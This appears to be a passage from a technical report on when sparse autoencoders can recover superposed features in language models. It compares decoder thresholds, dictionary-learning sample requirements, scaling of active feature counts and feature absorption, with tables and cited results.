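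In their set-up, every feature i has a probe vector bᵢ, and the reading ⟨bᵢ, y⟩ must be within ε of the feature's true strength for every code with up to k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that order k² ln n dimensions are enough and that at least order (k²/ln k)·ln(n/k) are necessary. The earlier estimate of 20,000 dimensions for a million features with 100 active comes from the second formula with its constant set to one.

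The proof shows where the square comes from. If d is too small, any large enough group of features must contain a pair in which the probe for one feature responds to the other by more than ε/k. By a theorem about graphs, there must then be so many such pairs that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

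Neither bound guarantees much at the sizes in the example. The theorem behind the lower bound requires ε to be above √5·k^1.5/√n, which is about 2.2 here, more than twice the largest possible strength. Garg and colleagues were mainly interested in much smaller k, of order ln n. The constants in the upper bound's proof require over two million dimensions when ε is 0.5, which is enough for a million features to all be at right angles to one another.

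A cruder calculation suggests that 20,000 is still about the right size. Two directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If 100 such overlaps all have the same sign, they shift the reading by about 100/√d, which is below 0.5 only when d is more than about 40,000.

It doesn't help to let the probe point in a different direction from the feature, as the encoder and decoder weights of an SAE can, because the lower bound already allows for this. Adding a bias and a ReLU after the inner product doesn't help either. If the ReLU output is positive exactly when the feature is active, the inner product must already be higher whenever the feature is active than whenever it is inactive, so a plain cut-off would work as well. Garg and colleagues conclude that monotone functions like the ReLU leave the order of the requirement unchanged. They did not analyse decoders with two or more layers.

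### One pass through a ReLU

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied a decoder very close to an SAE encoder. Features are either on (1) or off (0), and the decoder computes

x̂ = ReLU(ΦᵀΦx + b)

Since Φx is the noise-free activation, this is the same reading step as in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. Recovery succeeds if x̂ is positive for exactly the active features, even if their estimated strengths are wrong.

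For this decoder there is an exact test of whether it works on every code with up to k active features. Consider one feature, i. When it is off, its reading is highest if the k features with the largest positive overlaps with i are on. When it is on, its reading is lowest if the k − 1 features with the most negative overlaps are also on. A bias that separates the two cases exists only if the "off" reading always stays below the "on" reading. For directions of length 1, this means that for every feature

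(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring signs) < 1

In the pentagon, every feature has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81. For k = 1 the sum is 0.31, so the decoder works. For k = 2 the sum is 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.43, so the decoder fails. The three directions 120 degrees apart do better because all their overlaps are −0.5. For k = 2 their sum is 0.5, so the decoder works. It fails only when all three features are on.

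This test requires only a list of inner products, unlike the restricted isometry condition. A researcher could run it on the dictionary learned by a real SAE, but the result would describe that dictionary and not necessarily the model's own.

How well could the best possible arrangement do? The limit comes from the Welch bound, which follows from a short averaging argument. Write all the inner products between the n directions in an n × n table. The entries on the diagonal are all 1. Because the directions lie in only d dimensions, the table has rank at most d, and this forces the squares of all its entries to add up to at least n²/d. Subtract the n diagonal entries and spread the rest over the n(n − 1) others, and the average squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the average, so

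μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than d, this is the rough 1/√d limit used earlier. A set of directions that meets the bound exactly is called an equiangular tight frame. Its overlaps all have the same size, so it is in a sense the best way to spread the directions out.

For a frame like this, the test is easy to apply. It adds up 2k − 1 overlaps of size μ, provided that some feature has enough overlaps of each sign. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that this is always so when n is greater than d + 1. The decoder therefore works as long as (2k − 1)μ is below 1. With a million features:

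| Dimensions (d) | Smallest possible coherence (μ) | 1/μ | Largest k that always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.01559 | 64.1 | 32 |
| 16,384 | 0.00775 | 129.1 | 65 |

Quadrupling the number of dimensions only doubles the number of features that can be active, because the limit grows as √d. The second result also leaves almost no margin for noise, since the overlaps add up to 0.9995 at k = 65.

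No frames of exactly these sizes exist. With two exceptions that don't apply here, 1/μ must be an odd whole number in a real equiangular tight frame, and here it would be 64.1 or 129.1. The figures are still a useful guide because the averaging argument applies to any set of directions. Extending that argument slightly shows that no set of a million unit-length directions can pass the test with k above 65 in 4,096 dimensions, or above 131 in 16,384.

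Random directions do much worse. For d = 4,096, the theorem for random directions only places the limit between 2 and 215 active features. A direct estimate of the largest overlaps suggests a limit of about 6.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These limits are low because they must hold for every combination of features, including those whose overlaps all shift a reading in the same direction. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the error in such a case is about 1.56, ten times the typical 0.16 given earlier. Keeping the worst-case error, k/√d, small requires d to grow as k², while keeping the typical error, √(k/d), small requires d to grow only as k.

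The ReLU decoder has the same split. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if each feature is on independently with probability k/n, the decoder gets every feature right with high probability for k up to order d/ln n. The proof requires the directions to be evenly spread, with coherence well below 1/ln n. The logarithm appears because each of the n features is another chance for an error.

The improvement is smaller in practice than the formulas suggest. With a million features and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem guarantees recovery only up to k = 16 for d = 4,096, even with the smallest possible coherence. That is below the worst-case limit of 32, so the theorem must be loose at this size. For d = 16,384, its better growth rate raises the guarantee to 86, compared with 65 in the worst case.

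Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved a similar result for plain inner products with random directions. For a fixed set of active features, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/p)

where p is the allowed probability that any reading is off by more than ε. With k = 100, a million features, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions. The requirement grows in proportion to k, as it does for an iterative solver, but at these numbers it is much closer to the 20,000 of the worst-case formula than to the solver's 1,310. Vompa's bound is somewhat cautious, although a Gaussian estimate of the same quantity still gives about 13,000. So the tenfold gap between solver and one-pass reader is not just a product of worst-case thinking.

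Vompa points out that, for such a reader, interference and noise count toward the same error limit because their variances add. For features of strength 1, noise with a squared length of 10 therefore adds about as much error as ten more active features. The tolerable noise shrinks as the number of features n grows, but only as 1/√(ln n). Going from a million features to a billion lowers it by about 14%.

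Whether typical or worst-case limits matter more depends on what the reader is used for. Training may well arrange directions so that common combinations are easy to read. For example, Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can share similar directions and reinforce each other. A rare combination like Christmas in July lacks this reinforcement. For safety work, such unusual combinations may matter most.

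### One-pass failure can be abrupt or gradual

All of these one-pass limits require all million features to be right at once. That is another all-or-nothing score, and relaxing it changes the limits considerably.

Take random directions, d = 4,096, a million features and active features that all have strength 1. The readings of inactive features then follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation √(k/d), and those of active features follow nearly the same curve around 1. One decoder marks everything above 0.5 as active. Another keeps the k largest readings, like a TopK encoder with the right setting. The F1 score of each follows from the bell curves:

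| Active features (k) | Inactive features above 0.5 | F1 with the cut-off at 0.5 | F1 keeping the k largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 690 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 12,000 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 55,000 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

With the fixed cut-off, recovery hardly changes as the number of active features doubles from 25 to 50, then collapses between 50 and 100. This drop meets the working definition of abrupt, although the interference grows smoothly. Recovery collapses because there are so many inactive features. At k = 100, each has less than a 0.1% chance of crossing the cut-off, but a million of them produce 690 false alarms alongside the 100 real features.

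Keeping the k largest readings avoids this. The implied cut-off rises with the interference, and F1 never falls by more than about 0.36 in one doubling, so the decline is gradual. Both columns use the same directions, activations and inner products.

An SAE trained from scratch on each model would learn new cut-offs, so the last column is probably the better guide to what happens as models grow. The fixed cut-off is more relevant within one model, when some tokens have many more active features than most of the tokens the SAE was trained on. Both calculations assume perfect directions, equal feature strengths and no noise, and none of these assumptions holds for real SAEs.

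### One dictionary, several thresholds

The table below lists the largest workable k for a million features. The solver figures come from the curve of Amelunxen and colleagues. The "typical" ReLU figures use a cut-off of 0.5 and require every feature to be right on 99% of tokens. The linear probe figures come from the lower-bound formula of Garg and colleagues with its constant set to one, so they are only a rough guide.

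| Decoder | Directions | Codes it must handle | k for d = 4,096 | k for d = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 solver | Random | Typical | 373 | 1,940 |
| One ReLU pass | Random | Typical | 32 | 130 |
| Linear probes | Best possible | All | 38 | 89 |
| One ReLU pass | Equiangular tight frame, if one existed | All | 32 | 65 |
| One ReLU pass | Random | All | about 6 | about 13 |

In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, an ℓ1 solver would comfortably recover the features, but the number of active features would exceed every one-pass limit in the table. Whether a network has crossed the threshold therefore depends on the decoder and the standard of success, so researchers can move the threshold without changing the network. Vompa, for instance, proposes an SAE whose encoder refines its estimate over several steps, which puts it somewhere between a single pass and a full solver.

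Training also matters, because it determines how many features the network stores. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied this in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average, and varying d. With enough dimensions, the trained network stored every feature. Below a critical d, it stored some features properly and gave the rest almost no room.

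The critical d grows as k ln(n/k), the same as in compressed sensing, even though the decoder makes only one pass. Training here minimises average squared error, a much looser standard than getting every feature right. Guo and colleagues also found that the share of stored features falls continuously below the critical point. When some features fire much more often than others, the network needs more dimensions to store them all, and it loses the rarest ones first.

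This supports the argument that a network gains nothing from features it cannot read. A network with too few dimensions might drop features before its dictionary became too crowded for its own decoder. An SAE with a similar decoder would then have fewer features to find but could still find them. The argument is weaker for real language models, which have many layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can carry out iterative sparse recovery across their layers. The proof doesn't show that trained models do this, but if they do, they could pack features more densely than any one-pass encoder can read, and an SAE could fail on features that the model still uses.

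## Placing real models against the threshold and tracing the effect of scale

The threshold depends on three numbers, and only the dimension d can be read directly from a real language model. Estimates of the active count k differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on what counts as a feature, so nobody can yet say with confidence which side of the threshold current models are on. It is easier to work out what kinds of growth would move a model across it.

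### Which growth paths cross the line

The simple rule for an iterative solver is d = 2k ln(n/k). Its constant of 2 is cautious, because the exact curve gives about 1.4 at the sizes used here. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the rule gives:

| Features (n) | Active count (k) | Dimensions needed | Do 4,096 suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,840 | Yes |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 2,760 | Yes |
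| 1,000,000 | 300 | 4,870 | No |

A hundredfold increase in n raises the number of dimensions required by 920, while tripling k raises it by about 3,000 and takes the model past the threshold. With k fixed at 100, the model would cross the threshold at about 78 billion features. With n fixed at a million, it would cross at k = 247 (or 373 on the exact curve).

Larger models also have more dimensions, so what matters is how fast k and n grow relative to d. Suppose k grows as d^β and n as d^γ, and call q = 2k ln(n/k)/d the load. A model crosses when q reaches 1. If a model starts at d₀, n₀ and k₀ and its width grows by a factor g, the load becomes

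q = 2(k₀/d₀) · g^(β−1) · [ln(n₀/k₀) + (γ−β) ln g]

If β is below 1, the power of g eventually beats the logarithm and the load shrinks towards zero, however large γ is. If β is exactly 1, only the logarithm can move the load. If β is above 1, the load keeps rising as long as n stays well ahead of k. Starting from the first row of the table, where q is 0.45:

| k grows as | n grows as | Growth in width before crossing |
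|---|---|---|
| constant | d² | Never crosses |
| d | d | Never crosses; q stays at 0.45 |
| d | d² | About 78,000-fold |
| d^1.5 | d² | About 4.3-fold |
| d² | d² | About 2.2-fold |

The exact curve delays the crossings. In the last row, for example, it gives 3.1-fold.

The exponent also affects how abrupt the failure would look across model sizes. In the earlier calculation for a solver with equally strong features, the squared error reached about 65% once k was 7% past its limit. If k grows as d^1.5, one doubling of width raises the load by over 40%, so a model family could jump from good recovery to failure between two neighbouring sizes. If k grows as d^1.05 with n/k constant, each doubling adds only 3.5%, so the same loss of recovery takes two doublings and the decline can look fairly gradual even though the threshold is sharp.

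### A limit that grows only as √d

For a single ReLU pass that must handle every combination of active features, even the best arrangement of directions has a limit of about

k = (√d + 1)/2

The limit now barely depends on the number of features. At d = 4,096, it is 32 for both a million and a hundred million features. But a model now crosses the limit whenever k grows faster than √d, which is a much easier condition to meet.

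A model with 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions is comfortably inside this limit. If k grows in proportion to d, the model crosses the limit when it is about 2.6 times as wide, with some 52 active features in 10,700 dimensions. The same growth never takes it across the solver's line if n also grows in proportion to d. A model with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions is already past the √d limit and would need about 39,600 dimensions to get back inside it.

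This is a worst-case limit. The typical limit for the same decoder grows as d/ln n, much like the solver's. So if k grows in proportion to d, the decoder could still recover the features in ordinary text while failing on a growing number of unusual feature combinations.

### Why an SAE's settings don't reveal k or n

The researcher sets how many SAE entries fire on each token, either directly in a TopK SAE or through the sparsity penalty, so counting them doesn't give an independent estimate of k.

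Suppose two researchers train SAEs with a million entries on the same 4,096-dimensional activations, one with 50 active entries and the other with 400. If each treats the SAE's settings as the model's own k and n, the first calculates that recovery needs 990 dimensions and concludes that the model has enough. The second calculates that it needs 6,260 and concludes that the model has too few.

An SAE's width, M, can also be too high or too low as an estimate of n. The SAE may split one of the network's features into several entries, as Shi and colleagues note, or it may have too few entries to cover the rare features. A good evaluation score doesn't show that the settings are right either. The survey cites SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points but that still score close to fully trained ones on several tests.

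The error in k matters more, because it carries through almost in full, while the logarithm shrinks any error in n.

### Neuron counts as a rough guide to growth

Counting neurons doesn't require an SAE. The neuron counts from inneratom-ai cover 23 open models. For each model, the test keeps the most strongly activated neurons on every token, sets the rest to zero, and finds the smallest number that keeps the rise in prediction loss to 2.9% or less. That number is about 14,000 neurons per token for the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 for the largest.

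Combining these counts with the widths and layer counts in the models' public configurations gives a rough estimate of β:

| Family | Growth in d | Growth in neurons needed | Implied β | Growth per layer | Implied β per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 8.4× | 20.5× | 1.4 | 6.0× | 0.8 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 5× | 6.1× | 1.1 | 4.3× | 0.9 |
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 2× | 2.3× | 1.2 | 1.2× | 0.2 |
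| Granite, 2B to 8B | 2× | 1.4× | 0.5 | 1.4× | 0.5 |

Three of the four families are above 1 when all layers are counted together, but none is above 1 per layer. It isn't clear which count is right. The residual stream accumulates what earlier layers have written, which favours the total. But Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers could be writing the same feature, and the total would count it more than once.

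The fastest growth in the table would take a model past the threshold within a plausible range of sizes. If a model started at d = 4,096, n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, and both k and n grew as Gemma 3's totals do, it would cross the threshold at about six times its starting width, or twelve times on the exact curve. At Gemma 3's proportions, those widths mean roughly 50 and 200 times as many parameters, respectively. With the per-layer exponent, the model would never cross the threshold.

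The test may also exaggerate growth because larger models have lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute change and a stricter requirement. The exponents for OLMo and Granite also come from a single doubling of width.

Neuron counts are even less reliable as estimates of k itself. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, according to *Neuron Persona Library*. If each were a separate feature in the model's 4,096 dimensions, the simple rule would allow about 278 to be active. Even the smallest Qwen3 model needs about 31,000 neurons per token, so on this assumption these models would exceed the threshold by a factor of a hundred or more.

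That is almost certainly an overcount. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, so a single feature can involve many neurons. The count also depends on the rule for choosing which neurons to include. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, leaving 7.8%, and loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai also counted a block of neurons that the first test had left untouched. The share was then about 18% under the same rule, and 12% when all neurons were ranked together.

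Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons and leaves the rest idle. Adding groups raises the total number of neurons without necessarily raising the number active on any token. If features follow the same pattern, this kind of growth mostly increases n, the total number of features, which makes recovery harder by less than a similar increase in active features would. inneratom-ai compared one such pair of models, from the Granite family. The number of neurons needed was still higher in the larger model, but mostly because it had more layers.

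### How overlaps change with model size

The remaining quantity is the overlap between feature directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied it with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network in which some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the training rule. One version of the rule shrinks the feature vectors, so the network stores only the most frequent features. Another pulls every vector towards length 1, so the network stores nearly all the features.

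With weak superposition, the loss comes from missing features. If the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^α (α above 1), the loss falls roughly as d^−(α−1), so how fast it falls depends heavily on the data. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between features. The average squared overlap falls as 1/d, and the loss falls at the same rate over a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match the toy model's predictions.

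A squared overlap of 1/d means that typical interference in recovery is about √(k/d). Widening the model reduces this interference if k grows more slowly than d, and leaves it unchanged if the two grow in proportion. The 1/d overlap also supports using random directions in the threshold calculations, at least on average.

It is much weaker evidence about coherence, which depends only on the pair with the largest overlap. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.016 and the largest is about 0.11. In a trained model, two near-synonyms could easily exceed 0.11 without noticeably changing the average. Much of the language-model evidence also concerns the vectors for tokens in the output layer. These are easy to identify, but they may be arranged differently from the concepts inside the residual stream.

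In the toy model under strong superposition, the number of features with vectors longer than 1 was about d²/2, until it included every feature. That would be 8.4 million features at 4,096 dimensions. This scaling is one reason to try n growing as d² in the growth paths above. Theory allows faster growth. For a simple autoencoder with a cubic activation function, bounds proved by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner let the benefit of superposition grow as d³, but only when features are so rare that about one in a set of d³ would be active at a time. Even then, the extra features would affect the threshold only through the logarithm.

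### What a network stores as it grows

So far we have treated n and k as properties of the text, which assumes that a network must store every feature in it. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, the number of features stored depends on a tradeoff during training between the fixed error from leaving a feature out and the interference from storing it.

Below the critical width, where the network has no room for every feature, balancing these two costs with the approximate loss formulas in the paper gives

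k_s · ln(n/k) ≈ c · d

where k_s is the average number of stored features active at once and c is a constant of order one. This has the same form as the solver's threshold. So a network that is short of width should stay close to the line as it grows, using each new dimension to store more features. Once it has stored them all, further width moves it away from the line. Neither stage involves a sudden crossing, although these rough formulas can't show whether a network in the first stage is just inside or just outside the solver's limit.

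In the toy model, the loss changes little with width d below the critical width and falls as 1/d well above it. Liu and colleagues found the 1/d pattern in language models, which suggests, if the toy model is a fair guide, that those models are wide enough for their features. This is the best available evidence that current models are above the critical width, but it is indirect. It relies on a loss curve to infer a property of hidden features, and other mechanisms can produce a similar curve.

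There is some evidence of the other stage too. Guo and colleagues cite Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka (2026), who trained narrow student models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that scales as k ln(n/k), the students' loss stopped at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

When feature frequencies differ, frequent features take up more of the available dimensions and suffer less interference. Rare features should therefore be the last to appear as models get wider. An SAE trained on a small model might miss a rare feature because the model never stored it. A larger model could store that feature, in which case its recovery would improve with scale.

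### If the neurons are already readable

The calculation assumes that the useful features are hidden in overlapping directions. Cammarata suggests that researchers may have been solving a problem that networks mostly don't have. In preliminary audits, about 90% of Qwen3-32B's neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

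Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Small versions had a neuron for cars in general, while large ones had separate neurons for many specific kinds of car. This growth raises n but need not raise k, since a picture of one car can still activate one car neuron. In the language-model counts from inneratom-ai, however, the number of neurons needed per token does rise with model size.

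Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the judge simulated a neuron's activity token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, but only where the neuron fires strongly.

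*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, by contrast, reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to several concepts. The two results may be compatible, because the 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment. A neuron can therefore pass their test and still do different jobs in different contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also found that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. If so, it might be possible to separate the concepts by how strongly the neuron fires, which a single cut-off cannot do.

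If Cammarata is right, the threshold is largely irrelevant inside the neuron layer. Researchers can observe each neuron's activation directly, so there is no code to recover. They can also read the dictionary of directions from the model's weights, because each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

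The residual stream would still be compressed. Linsefors argues that it needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer live components than there were neurons. The threshold would still apply to someone with access only to the residual stream, and the neurons that write to it would at least partly determine n and k.

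Features can overlap elsewhere in a model even if some neurons respond to only one feature each, and a neuron can respond to several features that don't overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features at right angles to each other but not lined up with individual neurons. Every neuron then responds to several features, although the features don't interfere. An SAE could recover the features of such a layer well even though its individual neurons are hard to interpret.

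### Features that are not single directions

The formula also assumes that a feature is one direction and that its strength is the distance along it. Some features need more than one dimension. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as a ring, which takes at least two.

A simple correction is to count each two-dimensional feature as two ordinary ones. With a million features and 100 active, that doubles both n and k, and the requirement rises from 1,840 dimensions to 3,680. With three dimensions per feature it rises to 5,530, which is more than the model has. A solver with information about which directions belong together could need fewer dimensions, but an ordinary SAE doesn't have that information.

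An SAE might instead give each day its own direction. Seven equally spaced points on a circle have neighbouring overlaps of 0.62, far above the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A one-pass ReLU decoder then passes the exact test when one day is active but fails when two are. This failure may be harmless if the days rarely occur together, but it makes a worst-case guarantee useless for text that compares two dates.

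*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. If ordinary activations worked this way, strength would not measure how much of a feature is present, and adding two features would not represent both, so there would be no definite k to put into the formula.

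The experiments show that how a network uses a direction can depend sharply on the direction's strength, which the sparse model leaves out. They don't show that ordinary activations work this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, and a network may respond strangely to inputs that it never produces itself. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take a more moderate position, accepting that some features have more complicated geometry than a single direction but citing work in which sparse coding still finds their local structure. In that case the threshold could apply to small pieces of a feature, with a larger k than a count of human concepts would suggest.

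## Thresholds when the feature directions must be learned

The thresholds so far assume a known dictionary. When an SAE has to learn the feature directions too, recovery can fail even when d is large enough for a solver with the true dictionary to succeed. More than one dictionary may fit the activations, there may be too few activations to identify the right one, or the search for it may take too long. The loss that the SAE minimises may also be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one, a problem that more data and computing can't fix.

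### When only one dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that any dictionary that reproduces all the data with k active features per activation must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its features, if two conditions hold. No two codes with k active features may give the same activation, and the data must include at least k + 1 activations, with random strengths, for every combination of k features.

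The proof uses the fact that activations with the same k active features all lie in one k-dimensional subspace. If another dictionary fits the same activations, and there are enough activations for each combination of features, its subspaces must match those of the first. The subspaces of two combinations that share a single feature intersect only along that feature's direction, so the feature directions must match too.

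The first condition is easy to meet, because almost every dictionary satisfies it once d is at least 2k (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016, *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*). For 100 active features that is 200 dimensions, far fewer than the 1,310 that an ℓ1 solver needs with a million features. The second condition cannot be met in practice at this size, because covering every combination of active features would take about 10⁴⁴⁴ activations.

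Garfinkle and Hillar also allowed for noise. They proved that the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to the noise, as long as the noise stays below a limit. Above the limit, the dictionary can lose a feature. In their example, two features are at right angles and never appear together. If the permitted error is 0.71 or more, a single dictionary entry halfway between them can replace both.

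They also covered dictionaries that are too wide, which matters because an SAE's designer doesn't know n. Suppose each feature appears in r of the combinations in the data. If M is larger than n, the theorem guarantees at least

n − (r − 1)(M − n)

of the true directions, provided M is below nr/(r − 1). In the best case, r is 2 (unless k is 1). A dictionary with 1.2 million entries for a million features would then contain at least 800,000 true directions, but one with two million entries would have no guarantee at all.

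### How many activations are enough

The figure of 10⁴⁴⁴ is sufficient but nowhere near necessary. A simple count gives a lower limit. N activations supply Nd numbers. The unknowns are nd numbers for the directions and Nk strengths, so exact recovery requires

N > nd/(d − k)

For a million features, 100 active and 4,096 dimensions, that is only 1.03 million activations.

In *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning*, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2013) used a method from statistical physics to analyze the recovery of random directions and random codes. They found that, without noise, recovery becomes possible in principle exactly at this counting limit, where the error of the best possible estimate jumps from a positive value to zero.

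Finding that estimate is much harder. Practical methods start with no information about the dictionary and improve their guess step by step. Krzakala and colleagues found a second, higher threshold below which these methods get stuck in a poor solution that no small change improves. They expect step-by-step methods to take impractically long to find the dictionary between the two thresholds, even though the data determine it.

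Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2014), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*, mapped this region in more detail. With half as many dimensions as features and very sparse codes, recovery is possible in principle from N = n, but their step-by-step algorithm needs N = 2n. The gap is wider when there are many more features than dimensions. In this report's notation, their formula implies that the algorithm learns nothing until N exceeds

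(n²/d) · (1 + v)²

where v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions without noise, that is 244 million activations, over 200 times the counting limit.

Recovery can also fail this way as models grow. If n grows as d², the number of activations required grows as d³. Suppose a laboratory always trains its SAEs on a billion activations. At 4,096 dimensions and a million features, that is four times the number the formula requires. At 8,192 dimensions and four million features, it is half the number required. Recovery could go from succeeding to failing in one doubling of width, even if k were small enough for a solver with the true dictionary to succeed.

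The number of activations the algorithm needs to learn the dictionary also depends on k. In the diagram of Kabashima and colleagues, this number grows without bound as k approaches the limit for the same kind of algorithm with a known dictionary. With a fixed training set, dictionary recovery therefore fails at a smaller k than code recovery does.

Whether the failure is abrupt depends on noise. For sparse codes without noise, the algorithm's error jumps from zero almost to what it would be with no information. As noise increases, the jump shrinks and eventually disappears, whereas noise barely moves the threshold for code recovery. In one case with half as many dimensions as features and 20% of the features active, noise with 5% of the signal's variance was enough to turn the jump into a smooth curve. Features in language models are probably much sparser, so the 5% figure may not apply to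 them.

These numbers are rougher than the ones for a known dictionary. Krzakala and two colleagues could not get their algorithm to learn a dictionary from scratch at the problem sizes they could run. The three of them and Maillard later showed, in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (2021), that the original calculation leaves out some correlations and is only an approximation, even for infinitely large problems.

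Later work better supports the general picture. *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025) describes later simulations of matrix factorisation that still show a distinct jump. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports a hard region in a related problem, learning a small neural network from examples. For some target functions, the standard training algorithm Adam took a time that grew exponentially with d to find the good solution.

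### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

Computer scientists have instead looked for fast algorithms that provably work. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) studied alternating minimisation in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*. This method estimates the codes from the current dictionary, uses those codes to improve the dictionary, and repeats. SAE training is closely related, but adjusts the codes and the dictionary at the same time.

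They proved that their version converges quickly to the true directions from a good enough starting point, and they gave a separate procedure for finding one. The guarantee holds for k up to about

1/(μ ln d)

where μ is the coherence. With the unknown constant set to one, a million features in 4,096 dimensions allow about 8 active features at the smallest possible coherence, and about 1 for random directions. Even these figures are generous, because the main theorems assume that n is at most a constant multiple of d and require a smaller k otherwise. Arora and colleagues add that in practice, too, alternating minimisation doesn't seem to work much beyond this bound.

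Their sample requirement is more encouraging. The table compares it with the others for a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with k = 100 features active, although this k is far outside the range their proof covers.

| Basis of the estimate | Activations |
|---|---|
| Counting unknowns | 1.03 million |
| Arora and colleagues, nk, without constants and logarithms | 100 million |
| Kabashima and colleagues, n²/d, without noise | 244 million |
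| Efficient algorithms before Arora and colleagues, at least n² | 1 trillion |
| Hillar and Sommer, every combination | 10⁴⁴⁴ |

Arora and colleagues also assume in their proof that features occur together about as often as they would by chance, up to a constant factor. If 100 of a million features are active on each token, a given feature is active on one token in 10,000, so two independent features appear together on one token in 100 million. If one feature appears only alongside the other, they appear together on one token in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the chance rate. The guarantee doesn't cover such pairs, which are probably common in language.

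### Why the lowest loss can belong to the wrong dictionary

Suppose two features are at right angles and each has strength 1 when active. Feature 2 appears only alongside feature 1, as "labrador" appears only alongside "dog". An SAE with two entries could learn the true directions, or it could learn the direction of feature 1 and the direction halfway between the two. The sum of the two features has length √2 (about 1.41), so the halfway entry can rebuild it alone at that strength.

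| Active features | L1 cost with the true dictionary | L1 cost with the halfway entry |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The wrong dictionary has the lower loss no matter how rarely feature 2 appears. In this simplest case of absorption, an SAE that minimizes the loss will learn the wrong direction for feature 2, even with unlimited data.

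*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proved a general version for an ideal SAE whose encoder always finds the best codes. An optimal dictionary never contains an entry that fires only while another fires, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. Dorrell checked a related condition on an SAE trained on the early language model GPT-2 Small. Among 14 million pairs of entries, none broke the condition on the text the SAE was trained for, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. A real SAE can therefore look optimal only on familiar text.

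The example is extreme because feature 2 never appears alone. If it sometimes does, the halfway entry can't rebuild those tokens accurately, and the best direction is a compromise between halfway and feature 2's own direction. The next table shows the direction with the lowest loss for a penalty weight λ of 0.1, ideal non-negative codes and no noise. The calculation keeps the first entry fixed on feature 1, which is reasonable if feature 1 often appears alone.

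| Appearances of feature 2 alone, per 100 joint appearances | Cosine between the learned and true direction |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
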